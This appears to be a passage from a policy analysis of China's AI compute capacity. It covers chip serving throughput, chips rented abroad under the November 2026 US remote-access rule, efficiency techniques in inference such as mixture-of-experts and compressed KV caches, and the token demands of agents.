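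DeepSeek's servers ran well below their theoretical limits. An H800 has the same 80 gigabytes of memory as an H100 and can read all of it in about 24 milliseconds. No step requires it to read more than that. According to Atlas Cloud, users received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so each step took 45 to 50 milliseconds, and the chips ran at half the speed their memory allowed, at most. They used even less of their arithmetic capacity. At 74 billion operations per token, each chip averaged about 205 trillion operations per second, a tenth of the H800's 8-bit peak.

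By that last figure, an H20 would have to run at nearly 70% of its peak arithmetic speed to handle the same traffic as an H800. Somala's figures show chips reaching only 30–50% even in training, and at that rate an H20 would deliver between two-fifths and three-quarters of an H800's tokens. DeepSeek's users sent 1.6 new prompt tokens for every token they received, which favours the chip with more arithmetic speed. So for serving, an H20 is worth much more than the 15% of an H100 it is usually counted as, but for this kind of traffic it is probably worth less than a whole H100.

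Speeds on similar hardware vary widely in other tests. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that a cluster of 96 H100s wrote 22,300 tokens per second on each eight-chip server, or about 2,800 per chip. DeepSeek's writing servers averaged 1,850 per chip over a day of real demand. vLLM reported 2,200 per chip on the H200, which is lower than the H100 result even though the H200 has faster memory. The tests used different software and text lengths, and either can easily affect speed more than a difference between chips.

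Public measurements of the H20 are scarce. In *NVIDIA H20 (8x)* (2025), one server running DeepSeek's V3.1 generated 865 tokens per second while handling 64 requests at once, 28% of the formula's maximum of about 3,050. One test with short prompts is weak evidence, but like DeepSeek's own figures, it suggests that a real system may deliver a quarter to a half of the formula's maximum.

### From one fleet to a country

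If every H100-equivalent in China served DeepSeek's early-2025 models as productively as those 1,814 chips, the country could process about 770 trillion tokens a day. This is far too high an estimate of capacity, because nobody uses every chip for serving or uses any chip fully.

Demand varies over the day, so DeepSeek needed 278 servers at the peak but used some of them for research and training at night. A company that kept all 278 serving customers around the clock would average 350 million tokens per chip. If 70% of China's chips went to serving, which is the middle of the range Heim and Huang gave for AI companies, the total would fall to about 440 trillion tokens a day. The true figure could easily be half or double that because the number of chips is very uncertain.

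The type of model matters at least as much, so an estimate of national token capacity means little unless the model is specified. DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated 16,000 Huawei accelerators. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that these chips might realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day, or 190 to 300 million per chip, when running V4 Pro, the larger of DeepSeek's 2026 models. With the smaller V4 Flash, the same chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day.

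The usual count also undervalues the H20 and overvalues Huawei's chips. It treats the 1.5 million H20s as equal to 224,000 H100s, but on DeepSeek's traffic they would probably perform as well as 600,000 to 1.1 million. That correction alone would reduce the American lead in serving capacity from about eight to one to about six to one. Huawei's chips, however, perform worse than their specifications suggest. The Ascend 910C counts as 77% of an H100, but McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that it performed about 60% as well. Epoch AI blames Huawei's less mature software, and notes that the choice of inference software can change the performance of identical hardware more than tenfold.

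The newest American systems are also better at inference than their arithmetic speed alone would indicate. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported a new index that accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic. Most of the recent chips are in the United States, so this advantage probably cancels much of the correction for the H20. A reasonable working estimate is that the United States had six to eight times China's serving capacity at the end of 2025, and the lead has probably grown since.

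### Scattered and idle chips

Both estimates of the stock count idle chips in full. ChinaTalk makes no deduction for chips that have burned out, and Epoch AI's ownership data counts chips on delivery, which can be months before they start running. If many Chinese data centres are only half used, the country has less usable capacity than the totals imply. It could have idle chips and overloaded chatbots at the same time if the chips belong to companies with few customers or run software that the popular models do not support well.

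Scattered chips can still serve models, as Somala argued. A server with eight H20s has 768 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold V3 at one byte per parameter, so even a tiny site can run a copy. But a small site has trouble attracting enough requests to run the model efficiently. In the H20 test, the server generated 38 tokens per second for a single user and a total of 865 for 64 users, more than 20 times as many. Unlike the operator of an isolated server, the operator of a large cluster can also spread a model's experts over many servers, as LMSYS did with its 96 H100s, so that each chip reads only a small part of the weights.

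China has some large sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes an operating data centre in Inner Mongolia with Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. That is less than 5% of the stock inside China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) puts the site at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

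Chips from different makers are also hard to combine into one training cluster because, as Cunningham explains, they use different software, number formats and communication systems. An operator can still give each maker's chips a separate job, such as serving a model or running an experiment.

### Training on the same chips

Huawei's chips fall further behind Nvidia's in training than in inference. Cunningham estimates that one GB300, Nvidia's leading chip of 2025, does the inference work of three to five Huawei Ascends but the training work of eight to ten. Training needs more arithmetic, and one slow or failed machine can hold up the whole run. These ratios come from a model rather than measurements, but DeepSeek's reported experience fits them. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascends, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and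 went back to Nvidia. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia for inference and has no current plans to train on them. That order equals half of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 950DT output for 2026, so it may take some time to fill.

Domestic chips can train large models, though. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham found the account technically plausible, but rated the model below the leading ones. He also estimated that training a model on the scale of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model from Moonshot, would take about 49 days on a cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs and about five days on the same number of GB300s. The headline of Li (2026), *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*,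 describes the resulting division of labour in the Chinese market.

This pattern counts somewhat against the deployment argument because, chip for chip, China's stock is better suited to serving models than to training them, which is closer to what the rival view predicts. Heim's argument could still hold if Chinese developers have enough good Nvidia chips for their frontier training runs, so that any shortage still appears in serving. But domestic chips ease that shortage first, so if Huawei raises its output, the controls' effect on serving should weaken sooner than their effect on training.

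## Counting the US chips that Chinese firms rent abroad

Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and elsewhere, and use them over the internet. These chips probably add between a third and a half to the stock inside China, so counting only the domestic stock understates how many chips Chinese developers can use.

### How many chips, and who rents them

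Cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, so King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated upper and lower limits. For the upper limit, she started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025, then subtracted chips sold to China, chips whose owners do not rent them out, and chips set aside for American frontier developers. That left about 9 million available to rent, which is weak evidence of how many chips Chinese firms rent. Her lower limit, 670,000, is based on reported deals, and she thinks the true number is close to it. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about the same number into China.

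A simulation by ChinaTalk's analysts, which King cites, put the number of rented chips at about 1 million H100-equivalents. A second ChinaTalk article estimated a total of 2.8 million, both rented and inside China, from the compute China would need to train and serve its models. Subtracting the 1.8 to 2.0 million inside China leaves 0.8 to 1.0 million rented. The writer acknowledged that much of this was guesswork, and a modest error in either total would cause a proportionally large error in the difference. Still, the estimates are reasonably close. If Chinese firms rent 670,000 to 1 million, American serving capacity at the end of 2025 was roughly four to six times China's, rather than six to eight times. American companies also use chips abroad, and counting those would raise the ratio somewhat.

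Most of the known customers are China's largest technology companies. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie also found that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities had sought restricted American technology through foreign cloud services. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the British company Nscale has Tencent and ByteDance as customers, and that Tencent will use 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times analysis of 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which found that companies with Chinese part-owners or Chinese customers had built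 at least 29 of them.

There is less evidence on how Chinese firms use the chips they rent abroad, but more of it concerns training than inference. Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers* describes a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training large language models in Southeast Asia, and that such training had increased steadily since Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. A developer that trains abroad can copy the finished weights to China and serve the model from there. By contrast, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* says that Moonshot wanted European capacity mainly for inference, though it also asked about training clusters.

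### Why renting was legal

US export controls applied to shipments of chips. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein. A Malaysian company that had lawfully bought H100s could therefore rent them to a Chinese developer.

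In late 2023 BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips going to any company headquartered in China, or with a parent headquartered there, whatever the destination country. A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, for example, could no longer buy the chips without a licence, but it could still rent them from a local company.

The status of the headquarters requirement then became unclear. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved it to another part of the regulations, so when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS answered a year later, on 31 May 2026. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and, according to BIS, still applied. BIS added that "bona fide" data centre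 operators could keep using the chips they had until further notice, but did not define "bona fide". The guidance covered who could receive chips and did not change the rules on renting them.

### The rule of November 2026

On 12 November, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were hurrying to rent chips abroad because they feared that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive would lead Washington to restrict the practice. Four days later, the US government released BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote.

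The licence requirement for data centres applies if the exporter knows that a site will give more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case. Morrison Foerster explains that operators must add up the compute at "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked to share resources and balance work as one. The requirement still applies after chips are delivered, so an operator that starts with other customers and later passes the threshold with Chinese ones needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale.

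Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, because it considers them less dangerous.

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them, because BIS considers diversion more likely there. Shipments to American companies are exempt from this second requirement if the companies file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Nscale's Indonesian deal with Tencent would fall under both requirements if the chips had not yet arrived, because Nscale is British and 6,000 GB300s are far above the threshold.

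BIS includes inference in its published reasoning this time. In the summary, it says it wants to stop Chinese companies from using American chips "to train" advanced models, but in the background section it refers to compute for "training or running" them. BIS ties both uses to military and intelligence threats and does not mention Chinese commercial growth as a target.

### What 760 chips can do

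Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s, or 15,800 TPP per chip. The new threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. B200s have about 36,000 TPP each, so an operator reaches the threshold with about 330 of them. Tencent's Japanese contract is for about 45 times that number.

A site with 760 chips could serve between five and six million daily users if each user asked for ten answers a day and each answer took 1,000 tokens. This assumes that each chip processes 350 million tokens a day, which DeepSeek's early-2025 fleet could average. At that rate, the site would process about 270 billion tokens a day, of which some 57 billion would be output. Long reasoning or agents would lower the number of users considerably.

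The same 760 chips could train only models well below the frontier. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 with about 2.8 million H800-hours, which would occupy the 760 chips for five months. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, the chips would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 operations, the size at which the abandoned control on model weights would have started to apply. They are adequate for experiments, however. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a trial model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of data needs about 8×10^22 operations, which the chips could complete in about three days.

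### Training or serving

Apart from the exemption for recommender systems, BIS counts a chip the same way whatever it is running. But the threshold restricts training more than serving, because serving is easier to divide among sites. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s at each of twenty unlinked data centres and put a copy of its model at each site, giving it 15,000 chips to serve customers. No operator would need a licence, provided that the sites had no other Chinese customers. The company could not easily use the same chips for one large training run. Connecting the sites would probably make them linked data centres, so their compute would be counted together.

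But dividing the work among unlinked sites would preserve only a small part of the capacity Chinese companies now rent. They would need nearly 900 such sites to keep 670,000 H100-equivalents, King's lower estimate. The 85 large data centres in the New York Times analysis would hold about 65,000, a tenth of that, if each were filled to the threshold. If BIS refuses most licences, Chinese companies will lose a good deal of serving capacity as well.

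The H20 may reduce that loss. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule identifies the chips it covers by export classification, and the H20 was designed to fall below those thresholds, so a foreign operator could apparently rent out any number of H20s to Chinese customers. It is unclear how common H20s are in the Southeast Asian servers that Alibaba and ByteDance used. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) describes the servers as running on H20s, while Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs* refers to H100- and A100-class chips.

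A developer that loses an Nvidia cluster in Malaysia can also turn to Huawei chips at home, which are a better substitute for serving than for training. It might then move its best Nvidia chips in China from serving customers to training, which would shift part of the loss to serving. But a strictly enforced rule should first affect large training runs and the bigger experiments, which fits the rival view better than the deployment argument. Heim assumed that China could always gather enough chips for a competitive model. Rented clusters made that easier, so the assumption was safer before November 2026 than it is now.

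### Enforcement and legal authority

Renting is hard to police in some ways. No chip crosses a border when a new customer logs in, and the customer may be a shell company several steps removed from its Chinese owner. BIS has told operators and exporters to check for indirect ownership, but they have a commercial reason not to check thoroughly. The exemption for recommender systems also makes policing harder. ByteDance needs many chips to choose videos for TikTok, and an operator may not be able to tell whether a customer is doing that or training a language model.

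Renting chips abroad is in some ways easier to police than smuggling them, because thousands of rented chips stay in one building under one operator, often on a contract of five to seven years. A smuggled chip can be hard to find once it is in a Chinese server room.

The legal objection starts from BIS's advice in 2009 and 2014 that cloud computing is not subject to the export rules. If so, BIS needs another basis for restricting it. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and also used it to impose the changes without prior notice and comment. BIS replies that the rule is a "logical extension" of existing controls. The rule requires a licence to export or transfer a chip, based on what the recipient will do with it, but not to provide the computing service itself.

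That reply is fairly strong for chips that have not yet left the United States, but weaker for chips that a foreign company bought lawfully years ago and has not moved since. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". For services that predate the rule, BIS threatens to withhold future chips, which it can do whether or not those assertions hold up. The threat should work on an operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but it will work less well on one whose data halls are already full and whose Chinese tenant has years left on the lease.

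## Allowing for more efficient inference

Developers can get more tokens from the same chip by changing the model or running their servers better, and Chinese companies have published many ways of doing both. But the earlier estimate of 350 million tokens per chip per day is based on DeepSeek's servers in February 2025, which already used several of these methods. Multiplying the estimate by the gains from those methods would count them twice, so only later improvements can raise it.

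### Using part of the model for each token

In a dense model, every weight takes part in producing every token. DeepSeek's V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In most of its layers, a small component called a router picks eight of 256 sub-networks, called experts, for each token, and one more expert handles every token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by DeepSeek's engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), puts V3's training at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model. The saving in inference is similar, roughly tenfold.

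Those two models differ in many ways besides their design. *K2-Horizon* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it covers two models from the same family. One is a dense model with 32 billion weights, and the other is a mixture of experts with 36 billion, of which 4 billion are active for each token. The mixture of experts scored within a few points of the dense model on every benchmark, with about a seventh of the active weights.

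The saving applies to arithmetic but not memory, because the router may pick any expert next and the chips have to hold them all. Developers therefore store the weights in fewer bits. Moving from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory the weights take up and the time needed to read them. When DeepSeek tested 8-bit training on two smaller models, the relative loss of accuracy was below 0.25%. Its 2026 models store most experts in 4 bits. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) notes that this does not yet speed up the arithmetic, since existing chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers.

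V3 can also predict one extra token at each step and check it during the next. The prediction is right 80–90% of the time, which makes answers appear 1.8 times faster. Zhao and colleagues add that this slightly lowers the server's total output, so it does more to speed up answers for users than to relieve a shortage of chips.

### Shrinking the cache

For each earlier token, a standard model stores a key, which later tokens are compared with, and a value, which they read if the key matches. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the size of this cache:

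bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each with eight key-value heads. For each token, every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, the key-value cache takes about 516 kilobytes per token.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores one compressed vector per token in each layer instead of separate keys and values. In V3 this vector has 576 numbers and takes up 1,152 bytes, a figure that *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) also lists. Across 61 layers, the vectors take up 70,272 bytes per token. Both byte counts match those of Zhao and colleagues.

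V3's cache is therefore about 7.3 times smaller than Llama's. Latent attention explains only part of the difference, since V3 stores about 3.6 times less per layer. The rest comes from V3 having fewer than half as many layers.

Suppose an operator keeps 60 of an H20's 96 gigabytes free for caches. The chip can then hold this many conversations at once:

| Length of each conversation (tokens) | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
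|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 106 | 14 |
| 32,000 | 26 | 3 |
| 128,000 | 6 | 0 |

At 128,000 tokens, a single Llama conversation needs 66 gigabytes and has to be split between chips.

The table assumes that the operator has spread the model's weights over many chips. On a single server with eight H20s, V3's weights fill 671 of the 768 gigabytes at one byte each, which leaves room for 43 conversations of 32,000 tokens. Llama's weights fill only 405 gigabytes, but each conversation takes more memory, so only 21 fit. V3's advantage falls from sevenfold to twofold, so the small, scattered sites that Somala counts in China's favour gain least from this design.

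Large caches were not an American peculiarity either. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, a much smaller model than Llama 405B, stores about 328 kilobytes per token.

Latent attention makes each entry smaller, but the model still compares every new token with all the earlier ones. DeepSeek avoided this in V3.2 with sparse attention. A scoring step that takes little compute ranks the earlier tokens, and the model reads only the entries with the highest scores. In some layers, V4 merges each short run of tokens into one entry and then selects among the merged entries. In other layers, it merges much longer runs and reads all the merged entries. With a context of a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache.

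*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) goes further by having layers share one cache and storing most of it at 4 bits per value. The main cache takes 890 bytes per token, 79 times less than V3's. A million-token conversation takes 0.89 gigabytes, plus a fixed amount for the most recent text. V3 would fill 0.89 gigabytes with fewer than 13,000 tokens.

V4.1-Flash also activates 8 billion weights to read a prompt token and 16 billion to write an output token, while V3 activates 37 billion for each. For the one day of traffic that DeepSeek published, excluding stored tokens, V4.1-Flash would need about 30% of V3's arithmetic. The older estimate of China's token capacity could therefore roughly triple if users accept this model, and rise further for long conversations.

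In Kimi K3, released in July 2026, Moonshot replaced the growing cache in 69 of the 93 layers with a fixed-size table of numbers that each new token updates. CodePointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* calculates that K3's cache grows by 27 kilobytes per token, compared with 105 kilobytes if every layer used latent attention. The tables take another 222 megabytes per conversation, so K3 saves memory only in conversations longer than about 2,900 tokens.

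SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) notes that a server that wants to reuse earlier work has to save copies of the tables at intervals, for example every 32,000 tokens, so memory use still grows with length. It also reports Moonshot's claim that generation is up to 6.3 times faster at a million tokens. But K3 activates 104 billion weights per token, more than three times as many as Kimi K2. Moonshot used much of the efficiency gain to run a larger model, and a chip running K3 probably serves fewer short answers than one running K2.

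### Running the servers better

Reading prompts and writing answers strain different parts of a chip, so they slow each other down when they run on the same chip. Moonshot's serving system, Mooncake, uses separate groups of chips for the two jobs. According to Mooncake's documentation, it also keeps caches in the servers' spare ordinary memory and on disks so that chips don't have to reprocess the same text. *Kimi Paper Reveals Inference Architecture, Handling 80% of Traffic* reports that the system handled 75% more requests in real use and achieved up to 525% more throughput in simulation.

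Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that over 90% of input tokens in coding work on K3 come from caches, compared with 56% of all input tokens on DeepSeek's servers in February 2025. Mooncake also rejects some requests early when it is badly overloaded, which avoids wasted work but leaves those users without an answer.

When a company offers many models, the chips serving unpopular ones sit idle between requests. Alibaba's engineers found that 17.7% of the chips in its model marketplace were handling 1.35% of the requests. Their system, Aegaeon, lets several models share a chip and can switch between them partway through an answer. In a trial described in October 2025, it cut the number of H20 chips needed for dozens of models from 1,192 to 213, or by 82%. The reduction would be much smaller for a popular model whose chips are already busy.

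Mixture-of-experts models also need fast links, because chips holding different experts exchange data at every layer. Zhao and colleagues calculated that this exchange would limit each V3 user to 67 tokens per second on ordinary network links between servers. The theoretical limit was about 1,200 on Nvidia's NVL72, which connects 72 chips by much faster links.

Huawei's CloudMatrix384 applies the same idea to 384 Ascend 910Cs. According to the blogger Jason's *Small by Design or by Default* (2026), it has 1.7 times the computing power of an NVL72 but uses 3.9 times the electricity. Huawei's engineers reported in 2025 that each chip generated 1,943 tokens per second with DeepSeek's R1, close to the average for DeepSeek's H800s and a good result for a weaker chip. But Huawei needs more than five times as many chips as Nvidia to build a system less than twice as powerful, which is a drawback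 for a country short of chips.

DeepSeek used software to reduce the delays caused by slow links. V4 handles its experts in small groups, so data for the next group travels while the chips work on the current one. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that inference ran 1.50 to 1.73 times faster than with strong existing software, and that DeepSeek tested the method on Nvidia and Huawei chips.

Multiplying all these gains together would give a more than thousandfold improvement, which nobody has observed. Each figure has a different baseline, and a smaller cache does little for a chip that is already limited by how fast it can do arithmetic.

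### Somala's 30-fold advantage

Somala used gains of this kind to argue that China could overcome its chip shortage. R1 cost about 1/27 as much to use as OpenAI's o1, and he treated this as a roughly 30-fold efficiency advantage. He supposed that controls left China with 1/15 as much hardware as the United States. Dividing 30 by 15, he concluded that China could run nearly twice as much inference.

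The figure of 30 comes from prices, which include profit margins. OpenAI had few rivals in reasoning models when it set o1's price, while RAND reported suggestions that DeepSeek's margins were thin. K3's price shows how unreliable Somala's method is. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) stresses that Moonshot did not price K3 as a discount substitute, charging $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. By Somala's method, China would have lost most of its efficiency advantage in eighteen months, even though its developers kept publishing improvements during that time.

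His figure for the hardware deficit probably errs in the other direction. CSIS projected that the United States would have only about three times as many AI chips as China at the end of 2025, although the American chips were better. The earlier estimates of serving capacity, with and without rented chips, gave the United States four to eight times China's capacity. If the United States had six times the capacity, China would need to be only six times as efficient to match it.

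The calculation also assumes that American developers do not adopt the Chinese methods. China's inference relative to America's equals the efficiency advantage that remains after adoption, divided by the hardware deficit:

| Remaining Chinese efficiency advantage | With 15 times less hardware | With 6 times less hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 30-fold | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 15-fold | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 6-fold | 0.4 | 1.0 |
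| none | 0.07 | 0.17 |

By Somala's own numbers, American developers would only have to double their efficiency to cancel China's lead, and they have had plenty of help. In 2025, LMSYS rebuilt DeepSeek's serving method on H100s and generated more tokens per chip than DeepSeek's own servers had averaged. *Beyond Query Memorization* (2026) notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a mixture of experts. So is Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which activates 55 billion of its 550 billion weights. On the day Kimi K3's weights came out, vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explained how to run the model with open software. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) also uses Moonshot's new attention method, which its developers found more accurate than their previous one.

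Somala foresaw that Chinese laboratories might withhold future breakthroughs. Adoption also takes time, because a new attention method usually requires training a new model. A Chinese advantage could therefore last for a model generation. But a lasting sixfold advantage, let alone a 30-fold one, is hard to believe when the methods and much of the code are public. The leading American laboratories publish too little about their efficiency for outsiders to measure the gap.

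### Substitute or multiplier

If both countries adopt the same methods, the ratio of their inference capacities stays the same. Alderson's *What GLM-5.3 Flash running on Chinese hardware actually means* makes this point about small models, which save compute for everyone. RAND's commentary adds that companies with hundreds of thousands of chips can use DeepSeek's discoveries to train stronger models. On this view, efficiency multiplies what a country can do with its chips, so the country with the most chips gains the most.

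More efficient inference can end a shortage even if the ratio of capacity between countries stays the same. Suppose users in each country want 100 units of inference in total, and China can supply 40 and the United States 240. If efficiency triples in both, China can supply 120 and the United States 720. The ratio is still six to one, but China can now meet all of its users' demand with 20 units to spare, while the United States has 620 to spare.

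More efficient inference can substitute for chips where the need for inference is limited, as it may be for a chatbot or routine office work. Where more inference keeps bringing an advantage, as in research, efficiency multiplies what each chip can do, so having more chips still helps. Efficiency therefore weakens the deployment argument's claim about serving users more than its claims about experiments and agents, at least while demand stays constant.

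The gains also vary with the hardware. Jason cites Nvidia's figures for running R1: $1.56 per million tokens on H200s and $0.10 on the NVL72. Nvidia is comparing its own old and new products, so the figures deserve some suspicion, but Zhao and colleagues' calculation about links also suggests that the hardware matters. Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more linked accelerators. Chinese companies cannot import an NVL72, so some of their own inventions work best on machines they have to rent abroad or imitate with Huawei hardware.

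Jason argued in March 2026 that such limits explained why the leading Chinese models stayed below a trillion weights. Within a few months, V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, and K3, with 2.8 trillion, had passed that size. His argument may still hold for the cost of serving models this large.

Better algorithms can make a compute shortage look smaller than it is. RAND reports that algorithmic progress has halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a Chinese company with a sixfold shortage can expect to do in about 21 months what an American company does today, but the American company will also have advanced by then.

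### Did scarcity cause these inventions?

The clearest evidence that it did is that a US threshold for the links between chips directly influenced the design of DeepSeek's V3. To comply with the 2022 rule, Nvidia cut the speed of the H800's links to other chips from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Zhao and colleagues describe several features of V3 as responses to that limit. For example, DeepSeek divided the experts among eight servers and let each token use experts on at most four of them, which reduced traffic between servers.

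The export rule did not create the memory problem that latent attention solves, because the H800 had as much memory as the H100. Any company that serves long conversations has that problem. Having few chips gives a company more reason to solve it, but so does having little money.

DeepSeek had other reasons to make its models efficient. In testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen traces its methods to High-Flyer, the investment fund it grew out of, where engineers already worked on making computing faster. Gradient Flow's *Why AI Efficiency Outruns Hardware Shortages* points to fierce competition among Chinese companies. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from South Korea, which faces no comparable US embargo. Its developers had a fixed compute budget and also chose a mixture of experts with latent attention. They were adopting DeepSeek's design, though, and a tight compute budget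 may encourage borrowing more than invention.

Some of the ideas began outside the Chinese companies now known for them. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* traces the separation of prompt reading from generation to two 2024 research systems, DistServe and Splitwise, and to Mooncake. V4.1-Flash borrows from an earlier design called YOCO, and its 4-bit cache follows an Nvidia format.

RAND's commentary rejects the idea that scarcity drives innovation, arguing that if it did, startups with little compute would lead the field. This argument is inconclusive because DeepSeek had thousands of good chips and a strong engineering team, which few startups have, and because a moderate shortage might spur invention where a severe one would stop it. The commentary makes a stronger argument that a shortage also limits experiments, including those that lead to more efficient models.

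Comparing companies would give better evidence. If the controls caused firms to invent efficient designs, those designs should appear mainly at the firms that lost access to the most chips, and only after they lost it. French or Korean developers with similar budgets and free access to Nvidia's chips should produce fewer such designs. DeepSeek's internal records of rejected designs would help even more, as would knowing what American laboratories had invented and kept secret.

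If export controls shaped these designs, the designs should also save whatever the controls made scarce. For a company that depends on H20s, that is computing power, particularly for reading prompts. V4.1-Flash halves the computation needed to read prompts, which is consistent with that explanation. But *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes the change to the spread of agents, which send models far more text than they get back, and an American developer would have the same reason to make it.

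## How reasoning and agents raise the compute needed per task

More efficient inference ends a shortage only if the number of tokens per task stays about the same, and agents have raised that number greatly. Michael Parekh's newsletter post *Add AI Tokens to US vs China AI metrics race* quotes a press estimate that a chatbot might use about 30,000 tokens to summarise *Hamlet*, while an agent can use up to 20 million on a minor coding task. Even if the second figure is an extreme case, the ratio of more than 600 to one is far larger than the roughly threefold saving that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash offers over V3.

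### Longer answers, repeated attempts and agents

The simplest way to use more compute on an answer is to let the model reason for longer before it replies. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Heim described a model that used to answer in one second and now takes ten, during which nobody else can use the chips. In practice, a chip processes many requests at once, so a long answer takes up one place in the batch rather than the whole chip, but generating ten times as many tokens still uses roughly ten times as much capacity.

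A developer can also run the model on the same problem several times and keep the best result. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a variant that scores unfinished answers and allocates further compute according to the scores. Both methods need a way to recognise a good answer. A test suite can do this for a program and a proof checker for a theorem, but for a medical opinion the developer may have to rely on another model's judgement.

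Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* that keeping the best of many independent attempts soon stops helping, even with a reliable checker. Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 long tasks. The agents ran on a model with only 27 billion weights, yet the teams also beat a frontier model on half the tasks at equal cost. A weaker model run many times can therefore sometimes replace a stronger one without costing more.

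Agents use so many tokens because they keep rereading their own history. An agent runs a command or opens a web page, the result joins the text of the conversation, and the model reads the whole text again before its next step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, then after n steps the model has read

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1,000 × n × (n + 1) tokens.

Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk on AI costs, says that an agent's task can involve 20 to 100 turns. The formula gives 420,000 tokens for 20 steps and 10.1 million for 100, so five times as many steps need 24 times as many tokens. Nearly all of these tokens are input, which matches what *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports about browser agents.

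These totals overstate the work the chips do. After 100 steps the text is only 200,000 tokens long, and a server that keeps the KV cache has to process each token only once. The other 98% of the input is repeated text, for which the server can reuse stored results. A company without enough memory or disk space to keep its caches has to process much of the text again, so a memory shortage also increases the compute it needs per task.

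### How much the extra tokens help

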